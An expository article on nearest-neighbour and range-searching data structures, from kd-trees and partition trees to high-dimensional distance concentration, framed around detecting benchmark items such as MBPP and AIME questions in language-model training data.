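# Nearest-neighbour and range search for finding near-duplicates and test items in language-model training data

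## What is a near-copy of a test item, and how does finding one become a geometric search?

Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored points closest to a given point, and range search finds those inside a given region. Both are methods from computational geometry that avoid checking every point. One recent use is to look for test questions in the text that developers train language models on. Each passage of text becomes a point, represented by a long list of numbers, and the hope is that passages with similar meaning end up close together.

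The test questions come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers. A model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced a small, typical benchmark called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Each of its 974 tasks has a problem statement (usually one sentence), a Python function that solves the problem, and three test cases that check a candidate solution by running it. The model reads the statement and the test cases and writes code, which counts as correct if it passes the tests.

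Developers and customers use such scores to rank models, choose between them and, increasingly, decide what to deploy. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that all of these uses depend on the score reflecting ability and not earlier access to the test. This is hard to ensure because training text comes from so many sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Austin and colleagues put all of MBPP online, where anyone can repost it and any web crawler can collect the copies. Test items can also get into training data without being posted online. A researcher who tests a model through its provider's interface sends the provider the questions, and some providers' terms allow them to train on what users send. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this as indirect leakage.

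*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, samples distilled from other models, and synthetic data can remain in the training text after the original questions are deleted. Simple test problems can also match training text without anyone having leaked them. The workers who wrote MBPP could consult the internet as they wrote, and many of its tasks are typical exercises from introductory programming courses.

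Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes the model's answer to a question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The task was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has least common multiple 2025, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n. The model calculated 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it wrote 237. That is the right answer, so a grader who checks only the final number would give full marks. The model had wrongly subtracted 1 in its working; the correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128. Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had stayed in the training data despite its filters.

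This problem is usually called contamination, meaning that the training data contains benchmark items, or texts close enough to them to affect the score. Decontamination means searching for such texts and removing them. Singh distinguishes whether a model was trained on an item from how much that changed the score, which the word "contamination" tends to blur. A model can be trained on an item and still give the same answer it would have given otherwise. Searching the training data directly addresses only whether the model was trained on the item.

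### One problem in six versions

Searching for near-copies requires a definition of a near-copy, but the field has no agreed definition, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) grades contamination by what leaked, from derivative content, to information about the benchmark, to items without their answers, to complete items with answers. Someone designing a search also needs a scale for how far a text can differ from the item's wording and still count as a near-copy.

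Task 475 in MBPP is "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value." (A Python dictionary is a table that pairs each key with a value, such as a name with a score.) An exact duplicate of this item is a training text that contains it verbatim, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate shares most of the item's wording. A semantic duplicate poses or solves the same problem in different words.

| Version | Training text | Kind |
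|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same sentence in a tutorial, with other line breaks | Exact duplicate |
| Light edit | "Write a Python function that sorts a dictionary by value." | Near-duplicate |
| Reworded copy | "Given players and their scores, return the pairs in order of score." | Semantic duplicate |
| Translation | A comment in Chinese asking for a sort by the dictionary's values, then code that does it | Semantic duplicate |
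| Changed numbers | The original sentence, with different dictionaries in the test cases | Near-duplicate that poses the same task |
| Related problem | "Write a function to sort a dictionary by key." | Near-duplicate that poses another task |

The Chinese passage is real, and the other rows are invented illustrations. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found the passage in a sample of the public training data for the language model Olmo 3. Its code puts the smallest value first, while MBPP's reference solution puts the largest first, so a model that copied the passage would return the pairs in reverse. Translations can also cross programming languages. The same sample contains a C version of MBPP's task of computing the volume of a sphere. A bug makes it return three quarters of the true volume, because C rounds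 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers. Spiesberger and colleagues still list the pair as equivalent, since the task is the same.

Changing the numbers matters less for a programming problem than for a maths problem. The numbers in MBPP are mostly in the test cases, and a function that sorts one dictionary will sort others too. Replacing 2025 in the AIME question with another integer usually changes the answer, so a memorised 237 would be wrong, though the same method would still work.

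The item in the last row differs from the test item by a single word but is a different task. Whether it counts as a near-copy depends on the definition, and published definitions differ a good deal. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition, under which a training item is a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This relation is not symmetric. An exercise in sorting a dictionary by any rule the caller supplies counts as a duplicate, because the test item is a special case of it, but an exercise in finding only the key with the largest value does not.

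The functional definition also counts problems that look nothing alike as duplicates. MBPP's task 125 asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. If each 0 scores +1 and each 1 scores −1, the task becomes the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text that poses that exercise as a duplicate. *IronLLM* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a text is contaminated only if its meaning and its evaluation target both match the benchmark item's. It excludes independently constructed related problems, so it would probably exclude the largest-sum exercise too. Two teams using these different definitions could search the same corpus equally well and report very different amounts of contamination.

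### From passages to points

A program that looks for shared runs of words will find the verbatim copy and, with some tolerance, the light edit. It finds little to match in the reworded copy and almost nothing in the Chinese one. Embeddings are meant to catch these copies. An embedding is a vector, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, ideally across languages too. Long documents are split into chunks, passages of bounded length that each get their own vector. Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of between 50 and 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

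The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors q and x it equals

cos(q, x) = q·x / (‖q‖ ‖x‖),

where the inner product q·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It is also symmetric, which duplication in the functional sense is not: the general sorting exercise has the same cosine to the special case as the special case has to it. A high cosine is therefore a reason to inspect a pair, and closeness need not mean copying.

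Since only the angle matters, one can divide every vector by its length beforehand. All the points then lie on a sphere of radius one, the cosine is simply q·x, and ordinary straight-line distance carries the same information. Expanding the square gives

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q·x = 2 − 2 cos(q, x).

A cosine of 0.8 thus corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4 and a distance of about 0.63. The distance is about 0.45 for a cosine of 0.9, 1 for a cosine of 0.5, and about 1.41 for a cosine of 0. Distance falls as the cosine rises, so ranking vectors from nearest to farthest also ranks them from highest cosine to lowest. Any data structure that finds nearby points by Euclidean distance can therefore find vectors with high cosines.

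### A threshold, a ball and a halfspace

Suppose someone wants every training chunk whose cosine to the dictionary item is at least t. Let q be the item's vector and x a chunk's vector. By the identity above, cos(q, x) ≥ t exactly when ‖q − x‖ ≤ √(2 − 2t), so the wanted chunks are those inside a ball of that radius around q. A request for every stored point within a fixed distance of a given point is called a radius query.

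With q fixed, the same condition, q·x ≥ t, is a linear inequality in the coordinates of x, so the points that satisfy it fill a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is perpendicular to q and lies at distance t from the origin. The halfspace and the ball cut the same cap out of the unit sphere, and since every stored point is on the sphere, they contain the same stored points.

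A two-dimensional example shows this. Let q = (1, 0) and t = 0.8. The ball around q then has radius 0.63, and the halfspace contains every point whose first coordinate is at least 0.8. The point (0.96, 0.28) has cosine 0.96 and distance 0.28, so it lies inside both regions. Both exclude (0.6, 0.8), which has cosine 0.6 and distance 0.89. Without the rescaling, the two regions can contain different points. For example, (2, 0) has the same direction as q but lies inside the halfspace and outside the ball.

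The search for near-copies is therefore a case of range searching, a problem that geometers have studied for decades. Agarwal's handbook chapter *Range Searching* defines the problem as storing a set S of n points in d-dimensional space so that one can quickly report or count the points inside any query range from a given family of regions. Typical ranges are rectangles, halfspaces, simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives) and balls. For unit-length vectors, a cosine threshold can be expressed as either a halfspace or a ball. A reporting query lists the suspicious chunks for a test item, a counting query gives their number, and an emptiness query checks whether there are any.

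### Queries and their errors

The simplest way to answer such a query is brute-force search, which computes the distance from the query to every stored point. It needs no preparation, and its running time is proportional to n. Agarwal notes that most applications query the same set many times, so processing the points once in advance can speed up every later query. This preprocessing builds an index, a data structure that lets queries skip most of the points.

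An alternative to the radius query is the nearest-neighbour query, which returns the k stored points closest to a given point. With k = 100, it returns 100 chunks even for a test item with no near-copies, and it misses at least 400 near-copies of an item that has 500. A radius query returns however many chunks lie within the radius, from none to a large part of the corpus, but someone has to choose the radius first.

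Many indexes for embeddings are approximate, which makes them faster but means they miss some of the points they should return. Suppose 40 chunks lie within the chosen distance of the dictionary item and an index returns 36 of them. Its index recall, the share of the truly near vectors that it returns, is 90%. A reader checks the 36 and finds 9 real near-copies, so the precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real near-copies, is 25%. If the corpus holds 20 near-copies of the item, the detection recall, the share of them that the whole procedure finds, is 45%. Switching to brute force would recover the four missing chunks and add at most four near-copies. At least seven would still be missing because their vectors lie beyond the chosen distance, and no improvement to the index would find them without increasing that distance.

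### Two searches

Model developers run two searches that are easy to confuse. A benchmark-against-corpus search compares every test item with every training chunk to find contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues ran one by computing the cosine between each benchmark item and every chunk they had embedded, and *IronLLM* describes another, over the instructions used in a late stage of training. A corpus-against-itself search compares every training text with every other to remove duplicates. The deduplication that Anthropic mentions among the cleaning steps for Claude Fable 5.1 is a search of this second kind, whatever the method. Deduplication can't replace decontamination, because a test item that appears only once in the corpus has no duplicate there and so isn't removed.

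The two jobs also differ greatly in size. The largest model that Austin and colleagues tested in 2021 was trained on a collection of 2.97 billion documents. Comparing MBPP's 974 tasks with each document takes about 2.9 trillion comparisons. Comparing the documents with one another takes about 4.4 billion billion, roughly 1.5 million times as many.

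## How do exact range-searching structures work, and what do they guarantee?

An exact range-searching structure returns every stored point in the query region and no others, so its index recall is always 100%. Structures differ in query time and storage, both of which depend heavily on the shape of the region. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes are fairly easy to search, while triangles and other simplices are much harder. Listing the points in a halfspace, as a cosine threshold requires, is easier than one might expect from its slanted boundary.

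The time and memory required depend on the number of stored points n, the number of dimensions d, and the number of points in the answer k. "Of order √n" means at most a constant multiple of √n once n is large. The constant can depend on d, which is assumed to be small and fixed. Agarwal warns that for almost all of these structures the dependence on d is exponential.

### Boxes and the kd-tree

In one dimension, a sorted list is enough for range search. Binary search finds each end of the interval in about log₂ n steps, or 20 for a million numbers, and the answer is all the numbers between them. For points in the plane, no single order works for both coordinates, so Bentley's kd-tree splits the points on each coordinate in turn.

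Take eight points in the square from 0 to 9:

A (1, 6), B (2, 3), C (3, 8), D (4, 1), E (5, 5), F (6, 7), G (7, 2), H (8, 4).

The first cut is the vertical line x = 4.5, which leaves four points on each side. Each side is then cut horizontally, and for these points both cuts fall at y = 4.5. This gives four cells: {B, D} at the lower left, {A, C} at the upper left, {G, H} at the lower right and {E, F} at the upper right. Vertical cuts then separate B from D at x = 3, A from C at x = 2, G from H at x = 7.5 and E from F at x = 5.5.

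A search for the points with x between 2.5 and 9 and y between 3.5 and 9 follows both branches at the first cut, because the query box extends across it. On each side, the box also extends across y = 4.5, so the search again follows both branches. At the upper right, the whole cell of {E, F} lies inside the box, so the search reports both points without checking their coordinates. At the upper left, the box lies to the right of the cut x = 2, so the search skips A and tests C, which is in the box. The box covers only a strip of the two lower cells, so the search tests B, D, G and H, and keeps H. The answer is C, E, F and H, found by testing five points instead of eight.

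The saving grows with n. Listing the contents of cells that lie wholly inside the box takes time of order k. The rest of the time goes on cells that a side of the box crosses, since the search has to open only those. Consider one vertical side, extended to a full line. It lies entirely to one side of any vertical cut, but a horizontal cut splits it. After one cut in each direction, the line therefore meets two of the four cells, each with a quarter of the points. In his lecture slides, Suri writes this as Q(n) = 2Q(n/4) + 2, where Q(n) is the number of cells the line meets, and the solution is of order √n. Slides from UC Irvine give a counting argument for the same result. The tree has log₂ n levels, and the number of cells the line meets doubles at every second level, which gives 2 to the power ½ log₂ n, or √n.

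In d dimensions the cuts cycle through the d coordinates, and the number of cells that a side of the query box crosses can double at all but one of every d levels. The query time is therefore of order n^(1−1/d) + k. The tree stores each point once and takes time of order n log n to build.

These are worst-case bounds, and bad cases are easy to construct. In *Geometric data structures*, Mareš (2023) places 2^t − 1 points on the diagonal, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and searches a thin vertical strip to the left of them all. The strip contains no points, but it extends to both sides of every horizontal cut, so the search has to follow both branches at every second level. With 1,023 points, it reaches about 32 nodes on the bottom level.

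### Range trees: faster queries for more storage

Bentley also devised the range tree, which avoids searching inside any cell that the box only partly covers. For the same eight points, it is a binary tree whose leaves hold the points in order of x, from A to H. Each internal node also keeps a list of all the points below it, sorted by y. The node above E, F, G and H has the list G, H, E, F, and the node above C and D has D, C.

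The query range for x, from 2.5 to 9, contains leaves C to H, which those two nodes cover exactly. In each list, a binary search finds the first point with y of at least 3.5, and every point from there up to y = 9 belongs to the answer. The first list gives H, E and F, and the second gives C.

An interval of x needs at most about 2 log₂ n nodes. With a binary search in each, the query takes time of order (log n)² + k. Fractional cascading removes one factor of log n by storing, for each entry in a node's list, a pointer to the matching position in each child's list. The search then looks up 3.5 only once, in the root's list, where it falls between B and H. From there, pointers lead to H in the right child's list and to A in the left child's list, and then from A to C in the list of {C, D}. Each step takes constant time, so the query takes time of order log n + k.

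The drawback is that every point is stored in one list at each level of the tree, which makes about n log₂ n entries, or 20 million for a million points. For a third dimension, each node of the x-tree holds a two-dimensional range tree on the other coordinates, and each node of that tree holds a sorted list. Each added dimension multiplies both the storage and the search time by another factor of log n, so in d dimensions the storage is of order n (log n)^(d−1) and the query time is of order (log n)^(d−1) + k.

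*Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Range Searching* (Chazelle, 1990) showed that a structure with m units of storage needs at least order (log n / log(2m/n))^(d−1) additions to total the weights of the points in a box, on average as well as in the worst case. A range tree comes close to this bound. For listing points, Agarwal cites another of Chazelle's results, that a structure that reaches its data only by following pointers, and answers in time polynomial in log n plus k, needs storage of order n (log n / log log n)^(d−1). According to Agarwal, nobody uses these fast structures in real applications, even in two dimensions, because they take up too much space. The kd-tree and the quadtree, which repeatedly cuts a square into four equal squares, have weaker guarantees but remain popular.

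### Slanted boundaries and partition trees

Both structures depend on the query's sides being parallel to the axes. For example, a kd-tree can store Mareš's diagonal points with cuts midway between neighbouring points. The halfplane y ≥ x + 0.1 contains none of these points, but its boundary passes through every point's cell, so a search for the points in it visits all n cells.

Cheng (2023), in *On Geometric Range Searching and Its Variants*, takes Willard's 1982 remedy as the starting point of the modern theory. Two lines can always divide a set of points in the plane into four groups of equal size. The boundary of a query halfplane is a third line, which crosses each of the first two at most once and so enters at most three of the four regions. The points in the remaining region are therefore all inside the halfplane or all outside it.

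For the eight points above, the lines x = 4.5 and y = 4.5 are such a pair. If the query is the halfplane x + y ≥ 10.5, the search discards B and D together, because x + y is at most 9 in the lower-left region. It then searches the other three regions and finds C, F and H. Dividing each region again in the same way produces a tree. Its query time satisfies the recurrence Q(n) = 3Q(n/4) plus a constant, so it is of order n^0.793. For a million points that is about 57,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for √n.

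Finer divisions do better. If the points are spread evenly over a square, a 10 × 10 grid gives 100 cells of roughly equal content, and no line meets more than 19 of them. In a 100 × 100 grid a line meets at most 199 cells out of 10,000. In d dimensions, a hyperplane (a flat boundary, which is a line in the plane and a plane in space) meets of order r^(1−1/d) of r grid cells. Real data is rarely spread so evenly, and a grid over clustered points would leave most cells empty and a few overfull. Matoušek's partition theorem, from the early 1990s, gets the same crossing rate for any set of points by fitting the cells to the data. A partition tree applies the theorem as follows:

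1. Choose a large constant r and divide the n points into groups of between n/r and 2n/r points.
2. Enclose each group in a simplex, so that no hyperplane crosses more than c·r^(1−1/d) of the simplices, for some constant c.
3. Store the number of points in each group alongside its simplex.
4. Repeat the division inside each group until only a handful of points remain.

The search compares the query region with each simplex at the top level. If a simplex lies inside the region, the search adds the group's stored count or lists its points. If it lies outside, the search skips the group. The search opens only the simplices that the region's boundary crosses. A triangular region has three sides, so the search opens at most three times as many simplices as it would for a single line. The tree needs storage proportional to n.

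The constant c enters again at every level. Over log n / log r levels it multiplies up to n^(log c / log r), so the query time is n^(1−1/d) times a small extra power of n. A larger r makes this extra power smaller but doesn't remove it. Matoušek removed it in 1993, but according to Wang's *A Deterministic Partition Tree and Applications* (2025), the resulting tree is awkward to build on because its root has on the order of n^(1/d) log n children, whose cells can overlap.

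Chan's cleaner randomised tree of 2012 answers queries on n points in d dimensions in time of order n^(1−1/d) + k with high probability, where k is the number of points listed. It uses linear storage and takes expected time of order n log n to build. Each node has a constant number of children, whose cells are disjoint. Chan refines all the cells of a level together instead of treating each one as a separate problem. Suppose that, in the plane, a level has t cells and any line meets at most κ of them. After each cell is split into b parts, a line meets on the order of √(bt) + κ new cells, ignoring minor terms. The target for the new level, √(bt), is √b times the old target, while the contribution from κ grows only by a constant factor. If b is large enough, any excess over the target at one level therefore shrinks relative to the target at the next.

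Chan's algorithm goes through the cells in random order, whereas Wang's picks, at each step, a cell that relatively few hyperplanes cross. As in Chan's version, each hyperplane gains weight for every new part it crosses, so hyperplanes that have crossed many parts count for more in later cuts. The new rule increases the inherited term by a factor of log t, which Wang offsets by giving each node logarithmically many children instead of a constant number. The resulting tree has linear size, uses no randomness, and takes only slightly more than linear time to build. It counts the points in a simplex in n^(1−1/d) time divided by a small power of log n. Wang stops dividing a group when very few points remain, and precomputes the answers to all possible queries on such small groups.

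### What the lower bound for simplices rules out

Wang's count appears to violate a well-known lower bound. Chazelle (1989) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Polytope Range Searching* that a structure on n points with m units of storage has a worst-case query time of at least order n/√m in the plane and (n/log n)/m^(1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. With storage proportional to n, these bounds become √n and n^(1−1/d)/log n respectively. Most researchers regard the log n as an artefact of the proof.

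The limit holds in the semigroup model. Each stored point has a weight, and a query returns the total weight inside a simplex. The structure holds m precomputed sums, and the query time is the number of additions needed to combine them into the answer. The time spent choosing which sums to use isn't counted, which makes the bound stronger. But the model doesn't allow subtraction, so a stored sum is useful only if all of its points lie inside the query. In the halfplane example, an ordinary program could subtract the five points below the line from the total of eight and get three. Wang's tree works because counting is a special case, in which a program can look up small answers directly instead of adding up arbitrary weights.

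Within the model, the bound largely rules out fast simplex queries with nearly linear storage. It holds with high probability even for points drawn at random from a cube, and it still holds if every query is a moved and rotated copy of one fixed simplex. Faster queries therefore need more storage. For a million points in the plane, a query takes about 1,000 steps with linear storage, and reducing that to 100 steps takes about 100 million units of storage.

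At the other extreme of that trade-off, a structure answers queries almost instantly but needs enormous storage. A standard transformation, duality, turns each stored point into a line and the boundary of a query halfplane into a point. The position of that point among the n lines determines which stored points the halfplane contains. The lines divide the plane into about n²/2 regions, so a structure can store the answer for each region and find the right one in about log n steps. A million points produce about 500 billion regions. In d dimensions the storage grows to order n^d, and simplices need several such structures nested inside one another. For three decades the best query time with that much storage was of order (log n)^(d+1). Chan and Zheng (2022), in *Simplex Range Searching Revisited*, reduced it to log n for counting and log n + k for listing k points.

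Chazelle's bound does not apply to listing. Afshani and Cheng (2022) proved in *An Optimal Lower Bound for Simplex Range Reporting* that, with linear storage, a listing query takes time at least of order n^(1−1/d) + k, which matches the query time of Chan's tree. They assume a pointer machine, in which a program can reach a memory cell only by following pointers from another cell, and they count only the pointers followed.

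The proof constructs many queries whose answers barely overlap. An example in the plane uses a grid of 10 columns and 1,000 rows, which has 10,000 points, and every line y = ax + b with integer a from 1 to 50 and integer b from 1 to 500. Each of these 25,000 lines passes through exactly one grid point in every column, so it contains ten points, and any two lines share at most one. A very thin triangle around a line is a valid query. To list the line's ten points in about ten steps, the structure must keep them close together in memory, and because the answers overlap so little, different lines can hardly share space. The structure therefore needs room for 250,000 entries, up to a constant factor, to serve 10,000 points. With only linear storage, some queries must take longer.

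Neither bound applies to queries with an approximate boundary. Agarwal describes a linear-size structure by Arya and Mount that returns every point in a convex region and may also return points outside it, up to ε times the region's diameter away. Its search time is of order log n + 1/ε^(d−1), plus the time to list the points.

### Listing the points in a halfspace

A halfspace has a single flat boundary, which makes it much easier to list the points inside it. One method in the plane peels the points into layers, like an onion. The outer layer is the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. Removing those corners and taking the hull of the remaining points gives the next layer, and so on. Of the eight points, seven lie on the outer layer and only E is inside.

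For the query x + y ≥ 10.5, the search starts at F, the corner farthest in the direction of the halfplane. Walking round the polygon one way, it finds H and stops at G, which is outside the halfplane. Going the other way, it finds C and stops at A. On the second layer it tests E, which is outside, and the search ends because a halfplane that contains no point of one layer contains no point of any deeper layer. Every layer searched except the last contributes at least one result, so walking round the layers takes time of order k. With suitable pointers between layers, a query takes time of order log n + k and the structure needs linear storage.

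Agarwal lists the same bound for three dimensions. In higher dimensions, Matoušek's structure takes time of order n^(1−1/⌊d/2⌋) + k with linear storage, up to logarithmic factors, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. It is a partition tree whose simplices need a low crossing rate only for hyperplanes with few points on one side. For those hyperplanes, the rate can be much lower than in the general theorem. If a halfspace contains many points, the search takes longer, but the k term accounts for the extra time because there are also more points to report.

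Counting has no such speedup, because the answer is one number however many points the halfspace contains. Cheng cites a lower bound by Arya and colleagues under which, for some kinds of weights, adding up the weights of the points in a halfspace is as hard as adding them up in a simplex. For listing the points in a halfspace, nobody has yet proved a lower bound that matches Matoušek's structure.

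### Turning a ball into a halfspace

The lifting map turns a radius query into a halfspace query in one more dimension. In the plane, it moves each point (x, y) up to height z = x² + y², so that all the points lie on a bowl-shaped surface. A point is within distance r of a centre (a, b) when (x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r². Expanding the squares and substituting z gives

z ≤ 2ax + 2by + r² − a² − b².

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it describes a plane. A point is inside the circle exactly when its lifted copy lies on or below the plane.

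The circle of radius 2 around (5, 6) corresponds to the plane z = 10x + 12y − 57. Point E, at (5, 5), is lifted to height 5² + 5² = 50. The plane's height there is 53, so E is below the plane and therefore inside the circle. F is also inside, because its height is 85 and the plane's is 87. C is outside, because its height is 73 and the plane's is 69. The plane's height minus the point's height always equals r² minus the point's squared distance from the centre, which for E is 4 − 1 = 3.

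Circles in the plane thus become halfspaces in three dimensions, and a linear-size structure can list the k points in a circle in time log n + k. Balls in three dimensions become halfspaces in four dimensions, where the exponent 1 − 1/⌊d/2⌋ is ½.

Lifting every problem and then applying the general simplex bound would raise the exponent for counting to 1 − 1/(d+1). Agarwal, Matoušek and Sharir (2012), in *On Range Searching with Semialgebraic Sets II*, avoid this by cutting the original space with a curved surface, the set of points where a suitable polynomial equals zero. Each resulting piece contains at most n/r of the points, and the boundary of a ball crosses at most on the order of r^(1−1/d) pieces. Points on the surface itself go into an auxiliary structure. Counting the points inside a ball then takes time close to n^(1−1/d), as it does for a simplex.

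For linear storage in three dimensions, the table gives the orders of growth and the resulting figure for a million points. Both leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the time to list the results.

| Query in three dimensions | Search time | One million points |
|---|---|---|
| List the points in a halfspace | log n | 20 |
| List the points in a ball | √n | 1,000 |
| Count the points in a ball | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
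| List or count the points in a simplex | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |

For counting points in balls, the known upper and lower bounds are further apart. *How hard is half space range searching* (1993) proves a lower bound of order n^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, for circular queries in the plane with linear storage. For a million points, n^(1/3) is 100, while the best structures need about 1,000 steps. The bound applies to adding up the weights of the points in a circle, so it doesn't conflict with the much faster methods for listing those points.

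Vectors of length one need no lifting, because any ball selects the same ones as some halfspace. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, listing everything within a given distance of a query therefore takes time log n + k instead of √n + k. Counting is also faster when the points lie on a smooth algebraic surface of dimension b. For linear-size structures, Agarwal gives a bound that lowers the exponent of n in the query time for simplex counting to just over 1 − 1/⌊(d+b)/2⌋. For the sphere, with d = 3 and b = 2, the exponent is just over ½, rather than ⅔ for points spread throughout the space.

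## Why do exact structures lose their advantage in hundreds of dimensions?

In two or three dimensions, a query on an exact structure checks a tiny share of the stored points. As the number of dimensions d grows, the exponents 1 − 1/d and 1 − 1/⌊d/2⌋ both approach 1, so the time bounds approach n, the bound for brute-force search. The table gives two of the linear-storage bounds for 50 million points as a share of n, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the time to list the results.

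| Dimensions | Box query in a kd-tree | Listing the points in a halfspace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 33% | 11% |
| 96 | 83% | 69% |
| 768 | 98% | 95% |

Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the halfspace bound falls to half of n only when the set has 2^384 points, a number with 116 digits. The omitted constants, most of which grow exponentially with d, raise the bound further.

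Range trees lose their advantage well before hundreds of dimensions. For 10 million points, log₂ n is about 23, so the (log n)^(d−1) term in their search-time bound is about 6.8 million in six dimensions and 158 million in seven. From seven dimensions on, the bound is worse than checking every point. Extra storage doesn't solve the problem either, because exact counting inside a ball seems to need space exponential in the dimension (Kalavas and Psarros, 2026, *Space-Efficient Approximate Spherical Range Counting in High Dimensions*).

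All of these are worst-case bounds, and real data may be kinder. Whether it is depends on how distances behave in high dimensions.

### Distances bunch together

When unit vectors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is a sum of 768 small positive and negative products that mostly cancel. The cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so most distances from a query are within a few hundredths of 1.41. Among 50 million such points, the nearest has a cosine of about 0.2 with the query and the farthest about −0.2. Their distances are roughly 1.26 and 1.55, so the farthest point is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest.

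This effect is distance concentration, the best-known part of the curse of dimensionality. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. They fix the number of points n, draw the query independently of the data, and let the dimension grow. If the variance of the distance divided by the square of its mean tends to zero, then for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest tends to 1. (The condition can also use a fixed power of the distance.) The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, each distance divided by the mean distance converges to 1. Because n is fixed, so do the smallest and largest of the n ratios.

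The coordinates don't have to be independent to satisfy the condition. In one of the examples that satisfy it, every pair of coordinates is correlated. Points on a diagonal line don't satisfy it, however many coordinates they have.

Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points to see how soon the effect sets in, since a limit theorem doesn't show this. For uniform random data in one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of 10 million times as far away as the nearest. The ratio fell by six orders of magnitude in ten dimensions, and was about 4 in 20 dimensions.

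The theorem assumes that the query is unrelated to the data, which is false when the corpus contains a near-copy of a test item, the case that matters for contamination. A passage whose cosine to the test item is 0.9 is at distance 0.45 in any number of dimensions, while unrelated random vectors stay near 1.41. Beyer and colleagues note that nearest neighbours remain meaningful for such approximate matches, and for queries that fall inside a tight cluster. Searching for near-copies is therefore still useful, but concentration makes it hard for a tree to avoid examining the rest of the corpus.

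### A ball that reaches every cell

A balanced tree on 50 million points halves the set about 26 times before it reaches single points. If each point has 768 coordinates and each cut uses a different one, the tree never uses the other 742.

Suppose again that the vectors are spread evenly over the unit sphere. The squares of a vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768. The median cuts fall close to zero, so a typical query is about 0.036 from each of them. The farthest cell is on the far side of all 26 cuts, only about √(26/768), or 0.18, from the query. The query ball has radius 0.63 for a cosine threshold of 0.8 and 0.45 for 0.9, so in both cases it reaches every cell. The search could start skipping cells only at a threshold of about 0.98.

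The near-copy at distance 0.45 is easy to recognise once a program has computed its distance, because that calculation uses all 768 coordinates. But the tree search has to choose which branches to skip using only 26 of them.

*What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* (Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim, 2000) describes traditional indexes in which a single query reads almost the whole index and a sequential scan is much faster. Beyer and colleagues reviewed published results for several indexes and concluded that a scan would have beaten some of them in as few as ten dimensions. Many of the original papers had not compared their indexes with a scan.

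### Intrinsic dimension

Real vectors are rarely spread evenly. In another simulation by Beyer and colleagues, all the points lay on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in two dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of dimensions needed to describe it, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. *Nearest-Neighbor Searching and Metric Space Dimensions* (Clarkson, 2005) surveys several ways to measure intrinsic dimension, and data structures that are provably good when one of these measures is low.

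*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of modern text embeddings using 10,000 texts from Wikipedia. The estimator uses the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In D dimensions the median ratio is 2^(1/D), which is 1.41 for a plane and about 1.02 for D = 36. For models that take an instruction or prefix saying what the embedding is for, the estimates were about 34 to 39 with passage prompts and up to 81 with query prompts. The vectors had up to 4,096 coordinates.

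This is a large reduction, though it may not be enough. With 36 dimensions in place of 768, the halfspace bound for 50 million points would fall from 95% of n to 37%. That is only a rough guide, since no theorem justifies replacing one number with the other. The estimate of 36 could also change in a corpus of billions of passages, where neighbours are much closer together than among 10,000. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* that a low intrinsic dimension can't be the whole explanation for why vector search works. They ran two popular approximate indexes on a million vectors and found that recall on random data had already fallen at 32 dimensions, while recall on vectors drawn from five clusters held up as the dimension rose.

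### How the SPRK-tree prunes

The most thorough recent test of exact radius search is by Bläsius, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Engineering Data Structures for Spherical Range Queries*. They compared their own structure, the SPRK-tree, with six existing kd-tree programs and four other published structures:

- a ball tree, which encloses groups of points in balls;
- a vantage-point tree, which divides points by their distance from a chosen point;
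- an R-tree, which uses nested boxes;
- SNN, which sorts the points along a single line.

They also implemented a uniform grid, a quadtree for any number of dimensions, and a brute-force search. The datasets had between a few hundred and 10 million points and between 2 and 960 dimensions, and every query ran on a single thread.

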